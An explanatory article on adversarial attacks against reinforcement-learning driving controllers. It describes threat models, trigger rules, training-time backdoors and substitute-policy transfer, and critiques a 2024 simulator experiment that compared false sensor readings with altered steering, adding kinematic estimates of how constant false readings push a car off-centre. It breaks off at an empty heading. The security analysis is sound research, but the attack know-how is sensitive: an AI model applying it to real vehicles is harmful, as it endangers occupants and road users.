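# Attacks on reinforcement-learning driving controllers: which are realistic and which are theoretical

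## How a learned driving controller works and what a threat model specifies

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts until well-rewarded behaviour becomes common. Researchers have used RL to train software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car, mostly in simulators. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, name Waymo and Tesla among the companies that also use it in their cars. The controller receives readings from the sensors and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. An attacker who can corrupt either the readings or the commands may be able to make the car leave the road.

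It is not obvious whether false sensor readings or altered steering is the greater worry. He, Zhao and Mori (2024), in *Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, called false sensor readings the realistic threat and altered steering mostly a theoretical probe, yet in their simulator it was the altered steering that caused crashes. Understanding this result requires some knowledge of what the controller does from one moment to the next and a precise description of what an attacker can do.

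### One control step

TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, is a free program with a simple control loop that is often used in this research. *Simulated Car Racing Championship Competition Software Manual* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) describes the version that competition entrants had to connect their drivers to. Every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, the simulator sends the driver a set of readings. These include the heading error θ, which is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the track, and the lateral deviation d, which is the distance from the centre line, scaled so that 0 is the centre, +1 the left edge and −1 the right edge. The driver has 10 milliseconds of real time to respond with a steering value between −1 (full right) and +1 (full left), plus throttle, brake and gear. Full lock is about 21 degrees. The simulator then moves the car and sends the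 next readings. At 120 km/h, the car travels about 67 centimetres between readings.

If the controller does not respond in time, the simulator repeats the last action, so an attacker can keep the steering at an outdated angle just by delaying the controller's messages.

RL has standard names for all this. The state $s_t$ is everything true of the car and road at step $t$: position, speed, grip, other traffic. The observation $o_t$ is the data that the controller receives, which may omit parts of the state or get them wrong. The policy $\pi$ is the trained rule that maps the observation to an action $a_t$, such as a steering angle. The car and road respond, and a new state results:

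$$s_t \rightarrow o_t \rightarrow a_t = \pi(o_t) \rightarrow s_{t+1}$$

(Many policies output a probability for each action and then draw one, which changes nothing important here.)

What the policy learns depends on the reward $r_t$, a number that it receives after each step of training. Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

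The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the policy effectively plans. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 steps per second, a crash one second away weighs about 60% as much as a crash now, and a crash five seconds away about 8%. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), for example, calculates the reward by scoring progress along the route, multiplying that score by penalty factors between 0 and 1, and subtracting a hard penalty for a collision or running a red light. Either event also ends the drive.

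Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that the reward matters only during training. A finished policy only turns observations into actions. It does not track a reward that would drop as the car headed for a wall, so unless engineers add a separate monitor, only the observations can show that something is wrong.

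### A few steering values or a continuous angle

One family of RL methods, Q-learning, trains a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and driving well afterwards. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, write the learning rule as

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Once trained, the controller computes a score for each available action and takes the highest. This works most naturally with a short menu. The driver that He and colleagues attacked has five steering values: 0.5, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.5. If those are on the simulator's own scale, they correspond to about 10.5 degrees, 2.1 degrees and straight ahead.

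A short menu of steering choices absorbs small errors. Suppose the score for a slight left is 8.0 and the score for straight ahead is 7.4, and a false reading changes them to 7.8 and 7.6. The slight left still scores higher, so the steering doesn't change and the attack has no effect. But if a slightly larger false reading reverses the order, the steering jumps by a whole level, which is more than 8 degrees between the slight and the hard left.

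A deep policy, one built from a many-layered neural network, can instead output the angle directly. The TORCS driver in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a single continuous output between −1 and 1. With such an output, almost any change in the observation moves the wheels a little. How far they move depends on how sensitive the network is to that change, and neural networks can be very sensitive to changes that an attacker has chosen carefully. Schott and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the large number of inputs. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the output. A driver that receives only d, θ and a few other numbers gives an attacker far fewer inputs to change.

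Whether a controller uses a deep network and whether its output is continuous are separate questions. Deep networks can also choose from a fixed set of actions, as the deep Q-network (DQN), one of the best-known RL methods, does. So when a controller with only five possible outputs is unaffected by a false reading, the coarseness of those outputs may be the reason, and we shouldn't expect the same of a network with a continuous output until someone has tested it.

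### End-to-end and modular driving

TORCS provides d and θ directly, but a real car has to work them out from cameras and other sensors. Engineers organise that work in two broad ways. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes a modular system as a series of separate stages for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, each passing a defined result to the next. An end-to-end system uses one trained network to turn sensor data into driving commands. An early example is ALVINN, a network with a hidden layer of 29 units that steered a vehicle in 1989 using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range map. The end-to-end approach is now the main direction of research, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a "decisive shift" towards it.

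In both modular and end-to-end designs, early errors carry through to later steps. Kapse gives the example of a modular car that misreads a traffic light, plans a wrong path and then crashes, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) also lists error propagation as a weakness of modular systems. The designs differ in what an engineer can inspect. A modular car produces intermediate results, such as "lane centre 40 centimetres to the left", which software can compare with a map or a second sensor. Demontis and colleagues warn that in an end-to-end car a false observation corrupts perception and planning at once, and that an error is hard to trace to its source when it enters at the perception level and only shows up in the controls.

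Many current systems fall between the two. In CLEAR, a large pretrained network proposes a path from a camera image, the car's speed and navigation instructions. The "action" of the part trained by RL is only a small correction to that path: four sideways shifts and a change of speed, all within fixed limits. A conventional controller then converts the corrected path into steering and throttle. An attacker could alter the corrections, the finished path or the final steering command. These would have quite different effects, because the conventional controller still acts on the first two, while a change to the third happens after that controller has produced its output.

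### Why feedback matters to an attacker

Because the control loop runs many times a second, a single mistake rarely matters. A car travelling at 120 km/h with its heading off by one degree drifts sideways at about 58 centimetres a second, or just over one centimetre per control step. If the next observation is correct, the policy steers back. But if the heading error lasts two seconds, the car drifts more than a metre, which puts a wheel over the line in most lanes.

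An attacker therefore has to make the error persist, and how it persists depends on whether the attack alters the policy's sensor readings or its steering commands. Sensor manipulation corrupts the evidence the policy uses to correct the car's position. If every lateral reading places the car 30 centimetres too far to the right, a policy that works to bring the reading to zero will hold the car steadily 30 centimetres left of centre. To cause a crash, the attacker needs a bigger offset, one that grows, or a stretch of road where 30 centimetres is enough. Action tampering leaves the readings accurate but works against the policy's corrections. If every steering command comes out slightly too far left, the car drifts, the readings show the drift, and the policy steers right until the two effects cancel, provided that it has enough steering in reserve.

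On this reasoning, false readings should be the more dangerous of the two. But Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the car only if it changes the policy's decision, while a change to the action or to the car's dynamics directly alters the next state and everything that follows. Which effect dominates depends on the controller, so only experiments can settle the question.

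Training also affects how well a policy recovers from errors. Rowe and colleagues explain that networks trained to copy recorded human driving become brittle outside the situations in the recordings, because one error leads to an unfamiliar state, where the next error is worse. A policy trained by driving in a simulator has practiced recovering from its own mistakes. That practice would probably help against an attacker too, at least in states like those it met in training. It won't help if there is no time to recover, and Demontis and colleagues note that the tight loop between perception, planning and control leaves little opportunity to detect an attack once it has begun.

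### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and timing. Demontis and colleagues' survey of 86 studies uses the headings goal, knowledge and capabilities. "Capabilities" covers both what the attacker can access and whether the attack happens before or after training, but it helps to treat access and timing separately.

The survey divides attackers' goals into three classes. An attack on integrity makes the car do something unintended, such as steering the wrong way in a turn. An attack on availability stops the controller from working or from learning its task. An attack on privacy extracts information, for instance by copying a company's policy from its observed behaviour. Most published attacks on a trained policy are designed to minimize its return, and a smaller number are designed to bring the car to a particular state. Lowering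 the return need not cause a crash. With a reward like CLEAR's, a car that stops in its lane and stays there also earns a low return, so a reported drop in return and a reported collision rate don't measure the same thing.

Attacks are usually divided by the attacker's knowledge into white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the policy's internals, and black-box attacks, where the attacker can only observe its inputs and outputs. Gray-box attacks involve partial knowledge. Demontis and colleagues consider full white-box knowledge unrealistic in practice but useful as a worst case. Lacking that knowledge is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because an attacker can train a substitute policy, work out an attack on it, and use that attack against the real one. Behzadan and Munir report that more than 70% of the false inputs they crafted for one DQN also worked on another they had trained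 in the same environment. They also distinguish knowledge of the policy from knowledge of its surroundings. An attacker who wants to strike as a car enters a bend has to know where the car is at that moment, however well they understand the network.

Access covers which data or objects the attacker can change, and by how much. The usual limit on size is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed at one time step. For an observation $o$ and its falsified version $o'$ this reads

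$$\|o' - o\| \le \varepsilon$$

A perturbation budget ε means little without its units. In TORCS, a budget of 0.1 on the lateral reading is a tenth of the distance from the centre line to the track edge, or 50 centimetres on a track 10 metres wide. On the steering value, 0.1 is about two degrees of wheel angle. There is no reason to treat these two changes as equally small, so anyone comparing attacks on readings with attacks on steering has to justify both budgets.

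An attacker can interfere with training or attack the finished policy, which researchers call a test-time attack. During training, the attacker can plant a backdoor. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. The attacker can also corrupt the policy for only one kind of place, so that the car always leaves roundabouts by the wrong exit. The condition that switches an attack on during a drive is its trigger, and a well-chosen trigger lets the attacker interfere less often. In game experiments that Behzadan and Munir review, perturbing a quarter of the observations at critical moments did as much damage as perturbing all of them.

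### Where attacks enter the loop

| Point in the loop | What the attacker changes | Example | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The road or objects on it, while the sensors work normally | A pattern painted on the street | Presence on the road, no contact with the car |
| Observation | The data that reach the policy | A blinded camera, or sensor data falsified in software | Proximity to the sensors, or a foothold inside the car |
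| Action | The command between the policy and the wheels | One steering value swapped for another | A foothold inside the car's software or network |
| Training | Rewards, training data or code | Rewards altered so that the car learns a different route | A way into the developer's training process |

The taxonomy of Demontis and colleagues also includes attacks that change the state directly. An attacker can do this with a line of code in a simulator, but on a real road they would have to physically move something, so there the attack is a kind of scene manipulation.

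Some intrusions affect the controller at more than one point. Behzadan and Munir observe that if the reward depends on distance to the destination, false satellite positions during training corrupt the reward as well as the observation. Tampering with the actuators during training changes both the car's actions and what the policy learns, because the policy then learns from the results of actions it didn't choose.

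Researchers have not studied attacks on all parts of the control loop equally. Demontis and colleagues tabulate the attacks that have been evaluated on driving tasks. These attacks change sensor data, paint the road, add objects, alter training rewards or use other vehicles, but none is listed as changing the steering command after the policy has chosen it.

### Two separate questions

Whether someone can carry out an attack and whether the attack exploits the learned policy are separate questions.

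Simulated results provide very little evidence of whether an attack is possible on a road. Demontis and colleagues find that researchers have not tried most published attacks on actual cars, that only a few studies limit attacks to changes an attacker could physically make, and that studies mostly leave out sensor noise, delay, weather and lighting. In a simulator, the researcher can overwrite a number directly. Whether anyone could overwrite the same number in a moving car depends on time, skill, equipment and access, which crash rates don't measure.

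A fairly direct way to test whether an attack exploits the learned policy or the car is to replace the policy with a conventional controller and repeat the attack. If a carefully computed change to the camera image sends the network off the road but doesn't affect the conventional controller, the attack exploits something the network learned, whereas if both crash, it exploits the car. Random errors of the same size are also a useful comparison, since a policy that fails under those as well is fragile in general, and the attacker gained nothing by computing the change carefully.

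Action tampering tests the learned policy in some cases but not others. Forcing the wheels to full lock at speed will crash a car no matter who or what is driving, so it reveals nothing about RL. Changing the steering by one level when the policy should still be able to recover does test it, even if no attacker could ever access the steering command.

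## The 2024 experiment that compared false readings with altered steering

He, Zhao and Mori presented their experiment on two posters in San Diego in late February 2024. The longer version was for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, by He and Mori, is a one-page account of the same work for a symposium on vehicle security and privacy. The numbers are the same in both, but only the NDSS version describes what the attackers know and can access.

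### The driver and the track

The driver that He and Mori attacked comes from Karavolos's 2013 work on Q-learning in simulated car racing. They chose it for its simplicity and wanted to contrast it with more complex RL systems, although they didn't test any of those. The poster for the NDSS version labels the driver "DRL", short for deep RL, but Q-learning doesn't need a neural network. In *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016), El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues cite Karavolos for the method and describe their own version, which stores its scores in a table. Since a table can't have a row for every possible reading, they used tile coding, which groups nearby values. Such a driver might, for instance, treat all heading errors between 0 and 3 degrees as the same.

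He and colleagues don't say which readings their driver uses or how finely it groups them, so readers can't tell from the posters whether a given error would register. It is also unclear whether the driver used TORCS's 19 range finders, which measure the distance to the track edge up to 200 metres away. If it did, it still had accurate information about the road during the attack, because the false data went only into the angle and position readings.

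Each run lasted 30 seconds on CG Speedway number 1, a track with no extremely sharp curves, and the speed limit was 120 km/h. A car can cover at most one kilometre in a run, and the driver makes about 1,500 steering decisions.

### When the attacks switch on

Both attacks use the same trigger, which depends on the heading error θ and the lateral deviation d:

$$(\theta < -\alpha \ \text{ and } \ d < -\beta) \quad \text{or} \quad (\theta > \alpha \ \text{ and } \ d > \beta)$$

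He and colleagues intend the first half to catch a car that is turning left while already on the left side of the lane, and the second half to catch the same thing on the right. The attack continues as long as the condition holds. They tried two pairs of thresholds. Trigger 1 has α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and trigger 2 has α = 0.1 and β = 0.1. Trigger 2 is therefore active whenever trigger 1 is, and also when the car is closer to the centre.

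They give no units for these thresholds. If they used the simulator's own readings, θ is in radians and 0.1 is 5.7 degrees. If they rescaled θ to run from −1 to 1, 0.1 would be 18 degrees, a very large heading error at 120 km/h. d runs from −1 to 1 between the track edges, so the distance in metres depends on the track's width. TORCS's track gallery, *Tracks*, lists Aalborg as 10 metres wide and Alpine 1 as 12 metres. On a 10-metre track, trigger 1 requires the car to be a metre off-centre and trigger 2 half a metre.

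The signs in the rule don't match the simulator's. In the manual by Loiacono and colleagues, d is positive on the left, so a car with d < −β is on the right side of the track. The manual doesn't define the sign of θ, but the code in Tutorials, Research and Thoughts' *Create Your First TORCS Racing AI Bot* calculates θ as the track's direction minus the car's, which makes it negative when the car points left. An example driver in Edwards (2017), *Clinet to commu with TORCS server*, is consistent with this because it steers left when θ is positive, which keeps a car on the road only if a positive θ means the car points right.

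A car that is left of centre and heading further left has a negative θ and a positive d, so it never satisfies the rule as printed. The printed rule instead selects cars that are on one side of the track and pointing back towards the middle.

He and Mori probably reversed the sign of one reading in their own code. Otherwise the attack would have switched off every time the car crossed the centre line, which would make the high number of crashes hard to explain. But anyone who rebuilt the experiment from the posters using the simulator's raw readings would attack the car at the wrong moments.

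The rule also leaves out the curvature of the road, so a car weaving along a straight can trigger it as easily as a car in a bend. Neither poster includes where on the track the crashes happened, which one would need to know to attribute them to off-centre turns in particular.

### The two attacks and their results

In the first attack, He and colleagues added an error of 0.1 or 0.3 to both θ and d, in the direction that made a collision more likely. In the second, they left the readings unchanged and replaced the driver's steering choice with a neighbouring value from its list of five: 0.5, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.5.

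| | False readings | Altered steering |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Realistic | Theoretical |
| Attacker | A malicious maintainer who plants code during fine-tuning | Someone who can read the policy's inputs and replace its outputs |
| Knowledge of the policy | Complete, including its parameters | Only what type of policy it is |
| Change | 0.1 or 0.3 on both θ and d | One step along the list of steering values |
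| Success rate | Close to zero | About 60% with trigger 1, 78% with trigger 2 |

He and colleagues report the first result in two slightly different ways. They write that the driver "remained unaffected", then in the next sentence that the success rate of "the three attacks" was close to zero. Two error sizes and two triggers make four combinations, and He and colleagues don't explain which three they mean or how many times they ran each.

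For altered steering, they do report the number of runs, 50, but it is unclear whether this means 50 with each trigger or 50 altogether. 50 with each trigger is more likely, because trigger 2's 78% crash rate is exactly 39 crashes in 50 runs, while no whole number of crashes in 25 runs gives 78%. On that assumption, the car crashed about 30 times with trigger 1 and 39 times with trigger 2.

With so few runs, the true crash rates could be quite different from the reported ones. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

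$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives a range of 46% to 72% for trigger 1 and 65% to 87% for trigger 2. The ranges overlap, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the two triggers were equally effective. Trigger 2 is active in more situations, so it is probably more effective, but the data alone don't establish that.

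The difference in crash rates between false readings and altered steering is much too large to be chance. Even if the "close to zero" result came from only 50 runs without a crash, the true crash rate would probably be below about 7%.

All of these ranges cover only the variation between runs of one driver on one track, and it isn't clear why the runs varied at all. Loiacono and colleagues say that TORCS adds no noise to its range finders unless the user switches it on. A trained Q-learning driver doesn't normally choose at random either, so fifty runs from the same starting point should be nearly identical, and either almost all of them should crash or almost none. Perhaps the starting position changed between runs, or some replies reached the simulator too late and it repeated the previous action. The driver may also have still been trying random actions, as Q-learning drivers do during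 training, in which case it was making steering errors even without an attack.

### Why an error of 0.1 was bound to fail

The smaller of the two reading errors had almost no chance of working, because of the way it combines with the trigger. Let $y$ be the car's distance from the centre line, on the same scale as d, and let $h$ be the angle at which it is heading further out. The attack is active only when $h$ is above 0.1 and $y$ is above 0.1 or 0.2. The most harmful error makes the car seem closer to the centre and better aligned than it is, so that the driver receives

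$$h' = h - \varepsilon, \qquad y' = y - \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.1, both false values are still positive whenever the attack is active, so the readings still show the car off-centre and heading outwards, but less than it really is. Any policy that has learned to stay on the road will steer back towards the centre, though a little more gently.

With ε = 0.3, the false readings can change sign. For example, if a car has just crossed the thresholds of trigger 1, with $h = 0.1$ and $y = 0.2$, its readings become $h' = -0.2$ and $y' = -0.1$. These describe a car on the opposite side of the track heading for the opposite edge. The right response to those readings is to steer outwards, which is wrong for the real car.

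How much damage this does depends on the controller. The two hand-written TORCS drivers mentioned earlier, neither of which learns anything, give an idea of the range. The one in Edwards calculates its steering as

$$\text{steering} = \frac{10\,\theta}{\pi} - 0.1\,d$$

In the example above, accurate readings would make the car steer inwards at 34% of full lock, but the false readings make it steer outwards at 65%. The formula gives heading far more weight than position, so the car settles into a heading of almost 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, away from the centre line and drives off the track.

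The driver from Tutorials, Research and Thoughts gives position much more weight. Its steering angle in radians is θ − d/2. Under the same attack, the growing distance from the centre gradually turns the car back, and when it is about 70% of the way to the edge its outward heading drops below 0.1. The trigger then switches off, the readings become accurate again, and the car can probably recover. (Both calculations ignore the short delay between turning the wheels and the car changing direction.)

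He and colleagues attribute the failure of the false readings mainly to the five-value steering, which absorbed small errors. That may be right, but rounding doesn't obviously explain why the attack failed with the larger error. The gaps between the steering values are 0.1 and 0.4, while an error of 0.3 in both readings shifts the steering in Edwards's formula by almost 1. Karavolos's driver may have survived because it responds strongly to position, or because it had other, accurate readings to rely on. Running the same attack on a hand-written driver would have been an easy way to find out. He and colleagues also seem unsure how big the errors were, since they call them "relatively large" when describing the attack and "small" when explaining why it failed.

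They also acknowledge that they didn't optimise the false readings; they added the same fixed amount each time. An attacker who knows all of the driver's parameters could use its scores to pick the false reading that leads to the worst steering choice. The attacker in the first threat model has this knowledge, but the experiment didn't use it.

### Altered steering was a much larger intervention

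The steering values are unevenly spaced, so moving to a neighbouring value is not always a small change. The step between 0.1 and 0.5 is four times as large as the step between 0 and 0.1.

The attack also takes effect when a correction matters most, with the car off-centre and heading further out. The driver should then steer towards the centre by either 0.1 (the mild correction) or 0.5 (the hard one). The hard correction's only neighbour is 0.1, so the attack reduces it from 10.5 degrees to 2.1 degrees. The mild correction's neighbours are 0, which cancels it, and 0.5, which strengthens it. He and Mori don't specify which they used, but an attacker who wants a crash would pick 0. If they also picked 0, the car could never correct by more than 2.1 degrees while the trigger was active.

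To compare the two attacks fairly, one could alter the steering directly at the same number of steps as the false readings did, and by the same amounts. If crash rates still differed, the reason would have to be the timing or direction of the changes.

An attacker with no limit on the size of the false readings could do everything the steering attack did, provided that the driver chooses each of its five steering values somewhere on the track. Each value would then have a set of readings that produces it, and the attacker could supply that set at any time. The experiment therefore compared a tightly limited attack on the readings with a loosely limited attack on the steering, so it provides little evidence about which kind of interference is more dangerous.

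He and colleagues also conclude from the steering results that larger changes to the actions make a crash more likely. They didn't test this, because the steering always moved by one place on the list and only the trigger varied. They further conclude that more frequent activation makes a crash more likely. This is plausible, but they don't report how often either trigger fired. Trigger 2 also starts earlier in each drift, which could matter as much as how often it fires.

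### The missing baseline

Neither poster gives a crash rate for the driver without an attack. This would matter a great deal if the driver was already unreliable, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. El Sallab and colleagues compared a Q-learning driver with one that had continuous steering, with no attacker, on a TORCS track with both straights and curves. The two did about equally well on the straights, but on the curves the continuous driver was excellent and the Q-learning driver was not acceptable. Their evidence is a plot of each car's path, without crash counts, and their Q-learning driver was not the one that He and Mori used.

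The failed attack partly fills this gap, because the same driver hardly ever crashed on the same track when its readings were false. Unless the false readings made it safer, it must also hardly ever crash without an attack, so altering the steering caused most of the crashes in the steering attack.

A driver with a low crash rate can still steer unsteadily. El Sallab and colleagues found that choosing from a few fixed steering values made the steering abrupt. A car that swings from side to side will often be off-centre and heading outwards, which sets off the trigger and leaves the car less room to spare each time. A driver that stayed within half a metre of the centre on a 10-metre track would never set off either trigger, so neither attack would affect it. The rates of 60% and 78% therefore depend partly on how much the driver wandered before the attack, which a record of θ and d from runs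 without an attack would have shown.

### Are the labels "realistic" and "theoretical" justified?

The threat models that He and colleagues describe don't support labeling false readings as realistic and altered steering as theoretical. The attacker who falsifies the readings is an insider who maintains the model, knows its structure and parameters, and plants undetectable code during fine-tuning (further training of an existing policy). The attacker who alters the steering knows only what type of model the car uses.

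Both attackers need similar access while the car is driving. They have to read θ and d at every step to know when the trigger applies, and overwrite data inside the car's software. An insider who can plant code that changes the readings could, in many systems, also plant code that changes the steering. As described, the steering attack is, if anything, easier, since it needs less knowledge and no involvement in training.

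The "realistic" label makes more sense for false readings in general, since an attacker can dazzle a camera without access to the car's software. He and Mori leave the malicious maintainer out of the shorter version, so its readers may well picture an attacker by the road. But that attacker would need to know when the car was off-centre and heading outwards, and then shift two readings by a chosen amount at that moment. The experiment avoided both difficulties by changing the numbers in software.

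The first threat model also includes a step that the experiment apparently left out. The planted code is supposed to make the model susceptible to false readings, but neither poster reports any fine-tuning. As far as the posters show, He and colleagues added errors to the readings of Karavolos's driver without changing the driver itself, so the near-zero success rate applies to an unmodified driver. An insider who had trained the driver to react badly to those particular errors might have caused many crashes.

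He et al. also describe altered steering as the stealthier attack, but they don't measure how easily a passenger or monitoring software would notice either attack.

They titled their results "preliminary experiments". They planned to study when attacks succeed and to design false readings for other RL methods, and they singled out continuous steering as an important case to test. None of the three authors appears to have published a follow-up.

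## Why a turn taken off-centre leaves little room for error

He and colleagues considered false readings especially dangerous in off-centre turns, when the car is already to one side of the lane and heading further that way. They didn't work out how much time such a car has before it reaches the edge. A simple model of the car's motion gives an estimate of that time and of how far a constant error in the readings pushes a car sideways.

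### Time to the edge

The kinematic bicycle model treats the car as a bicycle with wheelbase $L$ and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways. Let d be in metres, let d and θ both be positive to the left, and let $u$ be the angle of the front wheels. On a straight road at speed $v$,

$$\dot d = v \sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan u$$

where the dots mean rates of change. If the car has a margin $m$ between it and the edge, and its heading stays the same, the time to the edge is

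$$t = \frac{m}{v \sin\theta}$$

Suppose the heading error is 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) and the car is a fifth of the way from the centre line to the edge. On TORCS's scales, these are the thresholds of trigger 1 in the 2024 experiment.

| | Track, 10 m wide | Road lane, 3.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 120 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance off-centre | 1 m | 0.35 m |
| Margin | 4 m | 0.5 m, for a car 1.8 m wide |
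| Sideways speed | 3.3 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Time to the edge | 1.2 s | 0.36 s |
| Control steps of 20 ms | 60 | 18 |

The car on the track is moving more than twice as fast, but its margin is eight times as wide, so it takes over three times as long to cross it. Neither car leaves a person time to take over, because a driver needs roughly 1.5 seconds to perceive a surprise and react (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026, *Testing Between the Test Cases*).

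The track margin is measured from the middle of the car, as TORCS measures d, while the lane margin is measured from the car's side. Measured from the side, the track margin is 3.1 metres and the time is 0.93 seconds. But a width of 10 metres is narrow for TORCS's road circuits, which are up to 16 metres wide. He and Mori's track is probably now listed as G Track 1, which is 15 metres wide. There, a car a fifth of the way from the centre to the edge would have 1.8 seconds before its middle reached the edge.

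The estimate of 0.36 seconds to cross the lane line is slightly too long. Mammar, Glaser and Netto (2006), in *Time to Line Crossing for Lane Departure Avoidance*, measure from the front tyre, which is closer to the line when the car points outwards. On their test car, the front axle is one metre ahead of the centre of gravity. The same distance here would cut the time to 0.29 seconds.

Dividing the margin by the sideways speed is crude but suits such short times. *A comparison of different ways to approximate time-to-line crossing* reports three driving experiments in which this method did poorly during normal lane keeping, when drivers were constantly correcting. Just before a car crossed the line, though, the method was more accurate than one that allowed for the car's curved path.

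### Bends and tyre grip

The figures above treat the road as briefly straight. They also hold in a bend if the front wheels are at the right angle to follow it, because the car and the road then turn at the same rate and θ stays at 0.1. If the front wheels point straight ahead instead, the road curves away from under the car. Relative to the lane, the car accelerates towards the outside of the bend at $v^2/R$, where $R$ is the bend's radius. For a car that starts out pointing exactly along the road, Mammar and colleagues derive

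$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2m}{v^2/R}}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs a lateral acceleration of 3.9 m/s² to follow a bend with a radius of 50 metres. If it stops turning when it has half a metre of margin on the outside and no heading error, it reaches the outer line in 0.51 seconds. If it is also heading outwards by 0.1 radians, it takes 0.26 seconds. If it is heading inwards by the same angle, it gets 25 centimetres closer to the inner line and then drifts back across the lane towards the outer one.

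The policy also has to start correcting well before the car reaches the line, since the sideways motion takes some distance to stop. With $a$ as the sideways acceleration available for the correction, that distance is

$$s = \frac{(v\sin\theta)^2}{2a}$$

Tyres on a dry road can provide about 8 m/s² of acceleration, and following the bend already uses $v^2/R$ of it. A car drifting outwards in the 50-metre bend at 50 km/h has 4.1 m/s² left and needs 23 centimetres to stop drifting, which is just under half its margin. At 60 km/h it has only 2.4 m/s² left and needs 57 centimetres, so it crosses the line even if the policy reacts instantly. Rain also reduces what is left, and if the tyres can provide only 5 m/s², the car needs 84 centimetres at 50 km/h.

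A car drifting towards the inside of a turn is better off than one drifting towards the outside, because it can move away from the inner line by straightening its wheels. The risk therefore depends on which side of centre the car is on, but He and colleagues don't distinguish between the two sides in their trigger.

### Where a constant false reading puts the car

So far the car has simply been in a bad position. A constant error in the readings can put it there. Consider a conventional controller that steers in proportion to the two errors:

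$$u = -(k_1\theta + k_2 d)$$

Suppose an attacker adds a constant $\delta_\theta$ to the heading reading and $\delta_d$ to the position reading. The controller then steers by

$$u = -\big(k_1(\theta + \delta_\theta) + k_2(d + \delta_d)\big)$$

On a straight road, the car settles when it is neither drifting nor turning. No drift means θ = 0, and no turning means $u = 0$. Substituting both gives

$$d = -\delta_d - \frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\delta_\theta$$

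As in the earlier example of a car held 30 centimetres off-centre, an error in the measured position becomes an equal error in the car's actual position, whatever the values of $k_1$ and $k_2$. Adding an integral term, which keeps adjusting the steering until the measured offset is zero, doesn't help because the measured offset is itself wrong.

The effect of a heading error on the car's position is proportional to $k_1/k_2$, which is a distance. The controller in effect steers towards the point on the centre line that far ahead, so a small error in angle becomes a large error in position. Of the two hand-written TORCS drivers from the previous section, Edwards's has a ratio of about 160 metres on a 10-metre track, and the other has a ratio of 10 metres. A constant heading error of one degree would shift the first car by 2.8 metres and the second by 17 centimetres.

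In a steady bend, $u = 0$ is no longer the right steering angle. Let κ be the curvature, $1/R$, counted as positive for a left-hand bend. The front wheels then need an angle of about $L\kappa$, and this controller produces a steering angle only in response to an error. It has to run wide to generate the steering it needs:

$$d = -\delta_d - \frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\delta_\theta - \frac{L\kappa}{k_2}$$

This assumes that the controller measures d and θ at the rear axle, where a car without tyre slip points exactly along its path. *Course-Referenced Lateral Control of Trail-Following Convoys* (Kumar, Li and Darbha, 2026) proves a more general version that includes tyre slip and the car's load. It also shows that the last term disappears if the controller adds the correct steering for the bend in advance, which is called feedforward. Feedforward doesn't change the two bias terms, and it can give the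 attacker another way to interfere if it relies on a curvature reading that the attacker can falsify.

To see how the terms combine, take a wheelbase of 3 metres, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0.1$ radians per metre, with no feedforward. A 50-metre bend alone pushes the car 0.6 metres towards the outside. Adding a false position reading of 30 centimetres gives these resting positions:

| False reading | Straight road | Left-hand bend | Right-hand bend |
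|---|---|---|---|
| None | Centred | 0.6 m right | 0.6 m left |
| Car appears 0.3 m too far left | 0.3 m right | 0.9 m right | 0.3 m left |
| Car appears 0.3 m too far right | 0.3 m left | 0.3 m right | 0.9 m left |

A 1.8-metre car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it is over the line when it is 0.9 metres off-centre. In the opposite bend, the same false reading leaves the car better centred than it would be without an attack, so an attacker using a constant error has to choose a bend in the harmful direction or wait for one. A heading error of 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) has the same effect as the 30-centimetre error, because $k_1/k_2$ is 10 metres.

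Commercial lane-keeping systems also drift off-centre in bends, although by different amounts. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) fits a straight line to data from cars on the market and finds that they move outwards as curvature increases, by about 17 centimetres in a 50-metre bend. The fit explains about two thirds of the variation. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of such systems, includes deviations of almost 1.5 metres in bends with a radius below 20 metres. A car that far off-centre may have no room for error left even before an attack begins.

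### The same error on a track and in a lane

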